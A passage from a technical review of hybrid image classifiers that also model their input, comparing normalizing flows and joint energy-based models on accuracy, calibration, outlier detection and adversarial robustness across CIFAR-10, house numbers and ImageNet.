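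The network that produced these features was trained on labels and discards some of the information in the pixels. The density became more useful because it now described features that distinguish objects. Even so, 73% is well below the 93.2% that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which doesn't model the input, reached on house numbers in the comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues. Modelling the whole input therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier robust to outliers, and it didn't make the score-based classifier robust to blur either.

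## Normalizing flows with an adjustable weight on classification

Fetaya and colleagues gave the label about 3,072 times its natural weight, which raised their flow's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 83% and made its likelihood only slightly worse. That result is for a single weight, but other researchers have varied the weight step by step from pure likelihood to pure classification and measured accuracy, calibration and outlier detection.

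### Blended objectives before flows

Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, discuss a blend that several groups had already used for simpler models:

$$\alpha\,\log p(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,\log p(x,y)$$

Setting α = 1 trains a discriminative classifier, and setting α = 0 maximises the joint likelihood. Because log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x), the blend equals log p(y|x) + (1 − α) log p(x). The label term always has full weight, and α only changes the weight of the input term. One can therefore see the blend as ordinary classifier training with the input likelihood as a regulariser.

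Bishop and Lasserre object that, for α between 0 and 1, the blend isn't the likelihood of any well-defined model. It corresponds to p(y|x) multiplied by p(x) to the power 1 − α, and a density raised to a power no longer integrates to 1. So the usual statistical reasons for maximising a likelihood don't apply, though the blend may still work well in practice.

Their alternative comes from Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*. It uses two sets of parameters, θ for predicting the label and θ̃ for modelling the input:

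$$q(x,y)=p(y\mid x,\theta)\;p(x\mid\tilde\theta)$$

A prior, which expresses a belief about the parameters before seeing any data, controls how far the two sets can differ. If it forces them to be equal, the result is a generative classifier. If it treats them as independent, the labels alone determine θ, and the result is a discriminative classifier. Between these extremes, a penalty of ‖θ − θ̃‖²/(2σ²) ties the sets together, more tightly when σ is small. Every value of σ gives a proper model, so this way of blending the two classifiers avoids the objection.

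Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that a balance between purely generative and purely discriminative training worked best when labelled data were scarce. Bishop and Lasserre illustrate the reason with two horizontally stretched clouds of points in a plane and a model that can represent only round clouds. Each class has 200 training points, only two of them labelled. The purely generative fit put the boundary at right angles to the correct one because it modelled the stretched clouds as circles. The purely discriminative fit used only the four labelled points, and so missed the information about the clouds' shape in the other 396. Over ten runs, intermediate values of α gave the highest accuracy.

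Discriminative training could improve on the generative fit here only because the model of the input was wrong. If the data had come from round clusters, the extra freedom of discriminative training would have made the results worse. No normalizing flow fits photographs perfectly, so by this argument a likelihood term could reduce its classification accuracy, and the reduction should be smaller for a flow that fits them better.

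### A linear classifier on top of a flow

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, applied the weighted objective to a deep network. A flow turns the photograph into a code z, and a linear layer predicts the label from z. One pass through the network gives both p(y|x) and the exact density p(x). Training maximises

$$\sum_n\bigl[\log p(y_n\mid x_n)+\lambda\,\log p(x_n)\bigr]$$

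which is the older blend with λ = 1 − α. They give λ as a multiple of 1/D, where D is the number of values in the image. At λ = 1/D, the label competes with the average likelihood per value instead of the total. Even the largest weight they report for handwritten digits, 10/D, is only about 0.013, far below the λ = 1 of the true joint likelihood.

They offer another reason for a small λ. Maximising the likelihood encourages a flow to stretch the space around each image, which makes the code more sensitive to small changes in the input. Regularisers for classifiers usually penalise this sensitivity, so reducing λ acts somewhat like adding such a regulariser.

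In the first experiment, the normal images are digits and the outliers come from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. In the second, the normal images are house numbers and the outliers come from CIFAR-10.

| Normal images | λ | Classification error | Bits per dimension, normal images | Bits per dimension, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 87.74 |
| Digits | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 5.84 |
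| Digits | 1/D | 2.22% | 1.26 | 6.13 |
| Digits | 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 6.17 |
| House numbers | 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 |
| House numbers | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 |
| House numbers | 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 |
| House numbers | 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 |

The smallest weight brought most of the benefit. On digits, λ = 0.01/D caused about six extra mistakes in 10,000 images and was enough to separate digits from letters by their density. It also improved the probabilities on normal digits, lowering the average cross-entropy from 0.082 to 0.035. Going from 1/D to 10/D improved the likelihood by only 0.01 bits per dimension, while the error nearly doubled. Someone who only wants to detect outliers like these letters has no reason to accept that increase in error.

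Nalisnick and colleagues use the density to reject inputs. If p(x) is lower than for every training image, the system returns the overall class frequencies instead of the classifier's prediction. With this rule, the average entropy of the predictions on letters was 2.300, almost the maximum of 2.303 for ten classes, so the system must have rejected nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10 images the entropy was only 1.153 at λ = 0.1/D and 2.143 at 10/D, which suggests that many of them passed. The threshold is the density of the least likely training image, so a few odd house numbers in the training set could let many outliers through. The density histograms show a clearer separation than these entropies do, but the paper reports no outlier detection score to compare with other methods.

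The choice of outliers also helped. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the hybrid flow with house numbers as the normal images and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, but not the other way around. Flows rank the two datasets correctly only in the first case. The paper acknowledges that the rejection rule won't work everywhere.

In a separate experiment involving dataset shift, a model trained on 5 million flights predicted delays for the next 100,000. It assigned visibly lower densities to these later flights than to the training flights, reflecting the shift. Its typical error was 40.46, slightly worse than the best earlier result of 38.38, but its uncertainty estimates were much better.

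The hybrid flow can also learn from unlabelled images, as one would expect from the two-cloud example. With 1,000 labelled digits, its error was 6.61%, and adding the remaining digits without labels lowered it to 0.99%. Two other techniques for unlabelled data contributed to this result, so the improvement isn't due to the likelihood term alone.

### An information bottleneck for an invertible network

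Ardizzone and colleagues reached a similar objective from information theory. The information bottleneck is a general method for learning features Z of an input X that predict a label Y. It minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Y;Z)$$

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that reveal little about the photograph, and the second rewards features that reveal the label. A larger β puts more weight on the label, the opposite direction from λ.

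In an invertible network, Z determines X exactly. If X can take any real value, Z then contains infinitely many bits of information about X, because a real number has infinitely many digits. The first term is therefore infinite whatever the network has learned, so training cannot minimise it.

Ardizzone and colleagues solve this by adding random noise ε to each photograph before it enters the flow. The information that the noisy version carries about the original is then finite, though it grows without limit as the noise shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose X is a single value with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noisy value carries about 10 bits of information about X. If the noise is a thousand times smaller, it carries about 20 bits. Ardizzone and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.001, which is less than the step between consecutive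 pixel values, so the photograph hardly changes. Engineers already add noise when training flows, to turn whole-number pixel values into continuous ones.

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for photographs, so Ardizzone and colleagues substitute an estimate based on the flow's own probabilities, q. For small noise, the estimate of I(X; Z) is a constant plus

$$\mathcal L_X=-\log q(x+\varepsilon)$$

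The constant depends only on the noise, so they drop it. What remains is the ordinary loss for training a flow.

They describe this term as encouraging the flow to amplify the noise, so that the code contains less information about the photograph. That interpretation is doubtful because an invertible function can't change the true mutual information; anyone who has the code can undo the function. With fixed noise, training can only reduce how far the estimate exceeds the true value. For small noise, that excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of noisy photographs and the flow's model of it. The "bottleneck" therefore trains the flow to model photographs better, not to discard information about them.

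The second term becomes the log-probability of the correct label, so the whole loss is

$$-\log q(x+\varepsilon)-\beta\,\log q(y\mid x+\varepsilon)$$

Dividing this objective by β gives that of Nalisnick and colleagues, with λ = 1/β, but the architectures differ. In their hybrid flow, all codes follow one bell curve and a separate linear layer predicts the label. This network, like the flow of Fetaya and colleagues, is a generative classifier with a bell curve for each class y. Each curve has a learned centre μ_y, so the same centres determine both the likelihood and the classification.

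### Why the label term separates the classes

The easiest way to see how this loss differs from plain conditional likelihood, −log q(x|y), is to compare the directions in which each term moves the code z of a training photograph. Let m be the average of the class centres, weighted by the model's current class probabilities. If we ignore the stretching term, which doesn't depend on the class, gradient descent moves z as follows.

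| Term | Direction of movement |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, −log q(x) | m − z |
| Label, −β log q(y\|x) | β(μ_y − m) |
| Both together | (μ_y − z) + (β − 1)(μ_y − m) |

The likelihood term pulls the code towards all the centres, including the wrong ones. The label term pulls it towards the right centre and pushes it away from the others. At β = 1, the pull towards the wrong centres cancels the push away from them, leaving only μ_y − z. The objective is then the plain conditional likelihood, which pulls each code towards its own centre regardless of where the others are.

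Suppose the code is a single number, with the bobcat centre at 0 and the coyote centre at 1, and a photograph of a coyote has a code of 1. The two bell curves overlap so much that the model gives "coyote" a probability of only 62% (m = 0.62). Conditional likelihood doesn't move the code, because it is already at the right centre. With β = 11, the two terms together move it away from the bobcat centre with a strength of 10 × 0.38 = 3.8. The centres move apart for the same reason.

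Ardizzone and colleagues say that, without this push, the centres tend to collapse together and the flow models photographs almost independently of class. Overlap between classes still lowers the conditional log-likelihood, but only by the few bits of information in the label.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ardizzone and colleagues report the weight as γ = β/dim(X) because an image has far more dimensions than a label. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, γ = 1 means β = 3,072. Plain conditional likelihood has β = 1, so its γ is about 0.0003. The hybrid flow's weight λ converts to γ = 1/(λD), so the digit experiments with weights of 0.01/D, 1/D and 10/D correspond to γ = 100, 1 and 0.1.

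They trained the same invertible network with different losses and compared it with two discriminative classifiers, an ordinary ResNet and i-RevNet, which is an invertible network trained only to predict labels. The detection score comes from applying the typicality test described earlier to single images. The last column shows the score's geometric mean over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Model | Classification error | Bits per dimension | Expected calibration error | Average detection score |
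|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood term only (γ = 0) | – | 4.80 | – | 74.51% |
| Flow, plain conditional likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 4.17% | 73.92% |
| Flow, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.54% | 68.76% |
| Flow, label term only (γ → ∞) | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.81% | 61.25% |
| i-RevNet | 9.22% | – | 0.79% | – |
| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 0.76% | – |

Going from plain conditional likelihood to γ = 1 cut the error from 61.75% to 10.27% and raised bits per dimension by 0.44. Plain conditional likelihood is clearly a bad way to train this classifier. Ardizzone and colleagues also tried fixing the class centres apart from each other, but the error was still 40.04%.

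They recommend γ = 1 and write that the error and the likelihood are each only 10% worse than at the extremes. This is about right for the likelihood, since 5.25 is 9% more than 4.80. But the error of 10.27% is about 18% higher than the 8.72% of the flow trained with the label term alone, and 58% higher than the ResNet's error. The comparison with i-RevNet comes closest to the claimed 10%, since 10.27% is about 11% higher than that network's 9.22%.

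The error rate of the flow with γ = 1 is 3.8 percentage points higher than the ResNet's. Replacing the ResNet with an invertible network trained on the label term alone accounts for most of this gap (2.2 points), and adding the likelihood term accounts for the other 1.6. The 95% accuracy of the diffusion model by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that a generative classifier might lose less accuracy if it didn't have to be invertible.

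Calibration improved with γ = 1, though the expected calibration error was already below 1% for every discriminative model. The maximum calibration error, which measures the worst bin, improved more, from 29.29% for the ResNet to 3.25%. Ardizzone and colleagues did not include a ResNet with temperature scaling in the comparison, which might have removed much of that error without affecting accuracy. They also tested an ordinary network trained with a version of the information bottleneck. Its expected calibration error was 0.81%, no better than the ResNet's, so the improvement seems to come from modelling the input rather than from the bottleneck itself.

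The average detection score falls steadily as the label gets more weight, but the four sets of images behave quite differently.

| Model | Rotated colours | Drawings | Added noise | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | 70.68% | 85.74% | 91.14% | 55.82% |
| Plain conditional likelihood | 70.65% | 83.31% | 90.97% | 55.76% |
| γ = 1 | 78.80% | 67.30% | 77.19% | 54.59% |
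| Label term only | 57.04% | 90.29% | 50.24% | 54.40% |

Detection scores for noise fall sharply as the weight on the label increases, while those for the ImageNet photographs fall by less than 1.5 points. Drawings are easiest to detect with the label term alone and hardest at the recommended setting, while the reverse is true of rotated colours. No setting of γ is best at detecting every kind of unfamiliar image, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind to expect can't use these figures to choose one.

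The first three sets are also examples of dataset shift rather than outliers like the elk. They contain CIFAR-10 photographs with changed colours or slight noise, and drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes. Because the classes are the same, a good classifier should label many of the images correctly instead of flagging them. The table doesn't include the classification accuracy on these sets. Only the ImageNet photographs have different content, and even some of those show cats, dogs or trucks. Every version of the flow scores about 55% on the ImageNet set, hardly better than chance. The likelihood detects a change in the style of an image far better than a change in its subject, as the complexity-corrected likelihoods of Serrà and colleagues also did.

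The results for label confidence are more encouraging. Ardizzone and colleagues measured how much the entropy of the predictions rose on unfamiliar images compared with normal ones. For the ImageNet photographs, it rose by 0.61 with γ = 1 and by 0.34 with the ResNet, so the generative classifier became less certain, as it should on unfamiliar images. The label probabilities may therefore detect these photographs better than the density does. The table gives no detection scores based on label probabilities for the flows or the ResNet, so it can't show that the flow is the better detector overall.

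The flow can also generate images of each class, which show which features it associates with the label. For frogs it generated only textures, and Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that it uses only texture to recognise them. If they are right, a likelihood term did not stop this classifier from neglecting shape, even though the full code contains every detail of the photograph.

### The same objective on ImageNet

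The same four researchers then scaled the method up to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using full-size photographs of 150,528 values each (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020, *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*). They modelled the layout of their flow on ResNet-50, a standard network, but the flow needs about twice as many parameters and twice the computation. They call the mixing weight β, but it corresponds to γ because they divide the likelihood by the number of dimensions.

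The robustness test used ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The mean corruption error in the table measures how often a classifier mislabels these photographs, on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The detection score measures how well the likelihood separates corrupted photographs from clean ones.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Mean corruption error | Detection of corrupted photographs |
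|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.59 | – | 77.5% |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 98.5 | 67.9% |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 92.5 | 73.6% |
| 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 88.2 | 70.8% |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 86.8 | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 83.1 | 55.8% |
| ∞ | 76.27% | 47.01 | 83.4 | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | 78.2 | – |

The flow trained only on labels came within 1.1 points of the ResNet's accuracy, so invertibility reduces accuracy only slightly on ImageNet. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), a review, cites an earlier result that agrees with this, for an invertible network without a likelihood term. Adding the likelihood term at a weight of 1 lowers accuracy by 9 points on ImageNet, compared with 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's larger photographs and hundredfold increase in classes may both require more network capacity, but the two experiments differ in too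 many ways to identify the cause.

The flow's accuracy approaches that of the ResNet only at settings where the flow is no longer a useful model of photographs. At β = 4 and above, the flow needs more than 8 bits per value to encode a photograph, which is more than an uncompressed photograph takes. Only the versions with β = 1 and β = 2 need fewer than 8 bits, and they are 10.1 and 5.7 points less accurate than the ResNet.

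More weight on the likelihood didn't make the classifier more robust to corruption. The mean corruption error was highest at β = 1, partly because accuracy on clean photographs was lower. But a second measure, based only on how much worse a classifier gets under corruption, was also lower (better) for the ResNet (109) than for any of the flows (113 to 119). Mackowiak and colleagues state that earlier claims of better generalisation under dataset shift don't hold for their model.

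They consider β = 2 the most robust setting because it detects many kinds of corruption. It scores about 95% for Gaussian noise and reduced contrast and 96.5% for fog, but 30.9% for snow and 44.1% for changes in brightness. Scores below 50% mean that the model tended to rate the corrupted photographs as more typical than clean ones. As on CIFAR-10, the corrupted photographs still show known classes, so the scores don't measure whether the flow would flag an animal outside its classes.

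The advantage in calibration did carry over. Among predictions with a stated confidence of at least 99.7%, the error rate should be at most 0.3%. The ResNet's error rate was nearly seven times that, and the flow's at β = 1 was nearly four times. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the layout of the classes is one reason. Similar classes have centres close together, so the model's predictions leave some uncertainty between them. When it labels a photograph "tabby cat", for instance, it should on average give "tiger cat" about a 20% chance in a choice between those two.

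### Deep hybrid models and the claim of perfect detection

A flow on pixels must model every detail of an image. *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao and Zhang, 2022) instead puts the flow on the features of a classifier. An ordinary residual network computes the features h, a linear layer predicts the label from them, and a flow models their density p(h). All three parts train together on the weighted objective, log p(y|x) + λ log p(x), with p(h) replacing p(x).

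They give a good reason to use the labels in outlier detection. Suppose the training set contains pictures of the digits 1, 2 and 3 in red and blue. A 2 in a new colour is a normal input if the labels name the digits, but an outlier if they name the colours. A density model trained without labels has no way to distinguish these cases.

Substituting p(h) for p(x) is valid only if the encoder roughly preserves volumes, because squeezing a region of photographs into a smaller region of features raises the density there. Cao and Zhang rely on spectral normalization, which SNGP and DUE use to preserve distances. They calculate that ten layers, each with a strict limit of 0.1, should change volumes by a factor of about 1.14, assuming that photographs vary in three independent ways. With 100 ways, the same formula gives about 93. They consider a factor of 2 safe only when normal inputs are about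 ten times as probable as outliers.

They also warn against making the constraint too strict, because outliers can be close to normal photographs in pixel space.

They reported an outlier detection score of 100% on several benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers and CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. They presented this result as a step towards safety-critical use, arguing that any lower score gives no guarantee. But even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the model will detect outliers outside the test set.

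Cao and Zhang did not release their code, so Schlumbom (2024) rebuilt the system from the published description for a master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, and searched widely for settings that would reproduce the result. In *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Schlumbom and Frank (2025) report good detection but never 100%, and say their results indicate that a perfect score is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their version may differ from the original because they had to fill gaps in the description, but they published their code, so other researchers can check their work. Until someone reproduces the perfect score, there is little reason to rely on it.

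They attribute the shortfall to a conflict between the classification and flow objectives, an explanation that bears on joint objectives in general. Detection is very sensitive to the balance between the two, and without careful tuning the features collapse. The joint objective suggests how this can happen. If the encoder halves the size of 100 features, the density of each photograph's feature vector rises by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or 100 bits, although the model has learned nothing new about photographs. The exact formula for p(x) would subtract those 100 bits, but the approximation p(x) ≈ p(h) does not. The flow's term therefore rewards the encoder for squeezing the features together, while classification requires the classes to stay apart. Spectral normalization is supposed to prevent the squeezing, but Schlumbom found that it did not preserve densities as the method requires.

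This defect is specific to one objective. The objective for a flow on pixels doesn't have it, because it includes the correction for stretching and squeezing.

Schlumbom also tested the system on a problem much like the elk problem, distinguishing invasive stink bugs in New Zealand from native species that look very similar. Detection was poor compared with results on the standard benchmarks. House numbers and photographs of animals differ in so many ways that separating them is little evidence that a system can separate closely related species.

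### Adding a flow to a finished classifier

If the classifier and the flow interfere with each other during training, one can train them separately. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, took a trained object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in an image, and trained a flow on its class scores with the objective of Ardizzone and colleagues. They left the detector unchanged, so its labels and accuracy stay the same and β affects only how well the system detects outliers.

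They also replaced the Gaussian for each class with a more flexible distribution. A flow is continuous, so it can't fully split one Gaussian into separate clusters, and thin bridges of density remain between them. An outlier on such a bridge looks like ordinary data. The flexible distribution can have several peaks, so the flow has less need to split a single one.

The table shows their outlier detection scores on Pascal VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, when some kinds of object were left out of training.

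| Detector | Pascal VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| Mixture of bell curves on the scores, no flow | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Flow, one bell curve per class, conditional likelihood | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Flow, one bell curve per class, bottleneck objective | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Flow, flexible classes, conditional likelihood | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Flow, flexible classes, bottleneck objective | 94.6% | 93.4% |

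The extra weight on the label helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other. It changed the results by 0.6 to 2.7 points, much less than the same weight changes the accuracy of a flow that has to classify images itself. The best flow is only 1.0 to 1.5 points better than the mixture of bell curves without a flow. The advantage is clearer at a low rate of false alarms. With 5% of normal objects wrongly flagged on Pascal VOC, the best flow caught 78.5% of the unknown objects, compared with 70.7% for the mixture without a flow and 60.1% for the highest class probability.

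Training the flow separately from the classifier removes the conflict with accuracy, but the flow can then detect only differences that the classifier's features preserve. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that more compact features often improve detection but collapsed features can harm it.

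## Energy-based classifiers that also model the input

Normalizing flows need an invertible network, which seems to cost them some accuracy. An energy-based model can use any network that turns a photograph into a single number, called the energy E(x). Low energy means high density:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all possible photographs, and dividing e^(−E(x)) by Z makes the density sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z for a deep network on photographs, so an energy-based model can rank photographs by density but can't give their likelihood in bits per dimension.

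### A density in the class scores

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the scores of any classifier already define such a model. If f_y(x) is the score for class y, one can read it as the logarithm of the joint density of photograph and label, up to the constant Z. Adding up the classes then gives the density of the photograph alone:

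$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. The energy of an input x is minus the log-sum-exp of its class scores, which is close to minus the highest score when one class scores far above the rest. Grathwohl and colleagues call a classifier interpreted and trained this way a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

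Suppose a classifier for bobcats and coyotes gives these scores to two photographs.

| Photograph | Bobcat score | Coyote score | Probability of "coyote" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 95.3% | −5.05 |
| Second | −4 | −1 | 95.3% | 0.95 |

Both scores are 6 lower for the second photograph, which could be the elk from the earlier example. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so both photographs get the same label probabilities. But their energies differ by 6, which makes the first photograph about 400 (e⁶) times as probable under the model.

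Adding the same number to all of a photograph's class scores leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so training on labels alone doesn't directly push scores up on familiar photographs and down on others. JEM adds a second term to the loss to do this.

### Training with generated images

The joint objective is again log p(y|x) + log p(x), with equal weight on both terms. The second term contains the unknown Z, but its gradient doesn't require computing Z:

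$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right]-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and x′ for images sampled from the model. Following this gradient lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of generated ones. The two effects cancel on average once the network can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones.

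To generate an image, the training program starts from an existing one and repeatedly changes its pixels to lower the energy, adding a little random noise each time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\frac{\partial E(x_t)}{\partial x_t}+\text{noise}$$

where η is the step size. Grathwohl and colleagues take 20 such steps for each training update. They usually start from one of 10,000 stored images left over from earlier updates, and 5% of the time from pure noise. The loss for that update is the cross-entropy plus the energy of the real photograph minus the energy of the generated one.

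The added terms also change how much a photograph still affects training once the network classifies it well. For the first photograph in the table, whose correct label is "coyote", one update pushes the scores as follows.

| Part of the objective | Push on bobcat score | Push on coyote score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.047 | +0.047 |
| Lower energy for the real photograph | +0.047 | +0.953 |
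| Both together | 0 | +1 |

Once the classifier is confident about a training image, cross-entropy barely pushes up the correct class's logit, which is how gradient starvation begins. The combined objective pushes that logit up with a gradient of 1 however confident the classifier becomes, and only the opposite push on generated images balances it. The classifier can therefore still learn a feature that no longer helps with the labels if it distinguishes real photographs from generated ones. Whether this happens in practice depends on how good the generated images are.

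The generated images are only approximate samples from the model. In theory, the step size that Grathwohl and colleagues chose requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that much noise would overwhelm the image, and they used 0.01 instead. They also noticed that recently started images almost always looked like frogs and older ones like cars. The number of sampling steps had become part of what the model learned, which couldn't happen if the sampling were correct.

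Training often failed. Occasionally a stored image had a higher energy than random noise, which produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than the rest and made the model diverge. Grathwohl and colleagues tried limiting the gradients, limiting the energies and skipping the unusual images, but none of these stabilised training without making the model worse. They mostly restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of sampling steps. It is also hard to check whether such a model is learning, because nobody can compute the likelihood.

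Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one training update of an ordinary classifier, so 20 steps make training roughly 20 times as expensive. Starting every image from noise was more stable but needed at least 80 steps. (The abstract promises "little overhead", but the discussion of related work calls this sort of training orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier.)

### Accuracy, calibration and detection in 2019

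Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales activations using the other images in the batch, so that each image's scores would depend only on that image. Their figures make it possible to separate the effect of this change from that of the joint objective.

| Dataset | Labels only, standard network | Labels only, no batch normalization | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
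| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| House numbers | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 74.2% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10, JEM is 2.9 points less accurate than the standard network, but modelling the input accounts for only 0.7 points of that gap. On house numbers, modelling the input made no real difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding the energy term to a network of the same design lowered accuracy by two points.

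These accuracies are surprisingly high for equal weights on the two terms, since the flow of Fetaya and colleagues reached only 57% on CIFAR-10 with that weighting. The way Grathwohl and colleagues split the joint likelihood probably explains much of the difference. When they trained the same network on log p(x|y) instead, its accuracy was 30.1%. A flow computes both parts exactly, so the split doesn't matter there. In JEM the density gradient is only a rough estimate, and the chosen split keeps its errors out of the label term. JEM is a good classifier, but the quality of its density is unknown, so its results don't show that full likelihood training lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points.

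Calibration improved most on CIFAR-100, where the label-only network was badly overconfident and JEM had an expected calibration error close to zero. On CIFAR-10 both models were well calibrated. Grathwohl and colleagues note that JEM, unlike methods such as temperature scaling, needs no extra labelled data, though those methods need far less computation. In another experiment they used only 4,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained the density on the remaining images without labels. This improved calibration further but, to their surprise, not accuracy.

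For outlier detection, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tried three scores: the density, the highest class probability, and how steeply the density changes around an image. They included the third because an image on a narrow peak can have high density without being typical. The table gives the outlier detection results.

| Model and detector | House numbers | Blended photographs | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity photographs | Average |
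|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, label confidence | 93% | 77% | 85% | 62% | 79.3% |
| Glow, density | 5% | 51% | 55% | 57% | 42.0% |
| JEM, density | 67% | 65% | 67% | 75% | 68.5% |
| JEM, label confidence | 89% | 75% | 87% | 79% | 82.5% |
| JEM, steepness of density | 83% | 78% | 82% | 79% | 80.5% |

Unlike Glow's density, JEM's does not rank house numbers above the training data. But it detects outliers less well than a plain classifier's label confidence on three of the four sets. JEM's own label confidence works best on average, though only because of its result on the celebrity photographs. The density detected random noise perfectly, while JEM's label confidence scored 41%, below chance. On images of a single colour, the density scored 51%.

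The generated images suggest that the model assigns higher density to simpler images. Within a class, the images with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds such as forest. The hundred images with the highest density were all cars. A bias towards simple images had also caused errors in the flows, and training the same network with cross-entropy as well evidently didn't remove it.

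### Later versions and the remaining loss of accuracy

*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, by Yang, Su and Ji, introduces SADA-JEM, which changes JEM's training in two ways. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low if the parameters change slightly. It also trains the density model only on unaltered photographs and keeps the shifted and mirrored copies for the classification term, because a density model would learn the copies as real data, including any artificial borders. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy than the original JEM, as well as better calibration, outlier detection and adversarial robustness.

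In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare several of these models with their own, EB-JDAT, on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives accuracy under a standard set of adversarial attacks. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 96.1% | 0% |
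| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% |
| JEM++, a faster and more stable version | 93.7% | 41.1% |
| SADA-JEM | 96.0% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial training with a million generated images | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 66.3% |

SADA-JEM is practically as accurate as the plain classifier, so modelling the input in the same network need not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. But sharpness-aware minimization can also improve ordinary classifiers, so a fully fair comparison would use it for both. Grathwohl and colleagues had found the original JEM considerably more robust to attack than a plain classifier, but very little of that robustness remained in this test.

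EB-JDAT builds on measurements of how much an attack changes the energy of a photograph. The average change was 10.2 for a plain classifier, 5.9 for JEM, 2.7 for SADA-JEM and between 1 and 1.5 for two adversarially trained classifiers. The models with smaller changes were also more robust. Adversarial training thus brings the energies of attacked and clean photographs together, while JEM does the same for generated and clean ones. Jiang and colleagues designed EB-JDAT to align the energies of all three.

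Their objective has three parts. Cross-entropy trains the label on attacked photographs, the usual JEM term trains the density on clean ones, and a new term handles the energy difference:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[\max_{\tilde x\ \text{near}\ x}\bigl(E_\theta(\tilde x)-E_\theta(x)\bigr)\right]$$

For each photograph x, training first searches for a nearby image x̃ with the highest possible energy, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference in energy between the two images. After this training, attacks changed the energy by 0.9 on average, the smallest average change of all the models.

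This doesn't show that aligned energies cause robustness. The energy is a function of the class scores, so any network whose scores hardly change under attack will have a small energy difference and will also tend to predict the same label. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with parts of the objective removed are more informative.

| Parts of the objective | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
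| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Plus the energy difference | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Plus the density of clean photographs | 90.4% | 64.6% |

In the version built on JEM++, cross-entropy on attacked images accounts for most of the robustness. The density term added about half a point of accuracy, not much more than the variation between repeated runs, and nothing to robustness. The energy difference mattered more for stability, since training with cross-entropy alone collapsed after 41 epochs and the other variants didn't.

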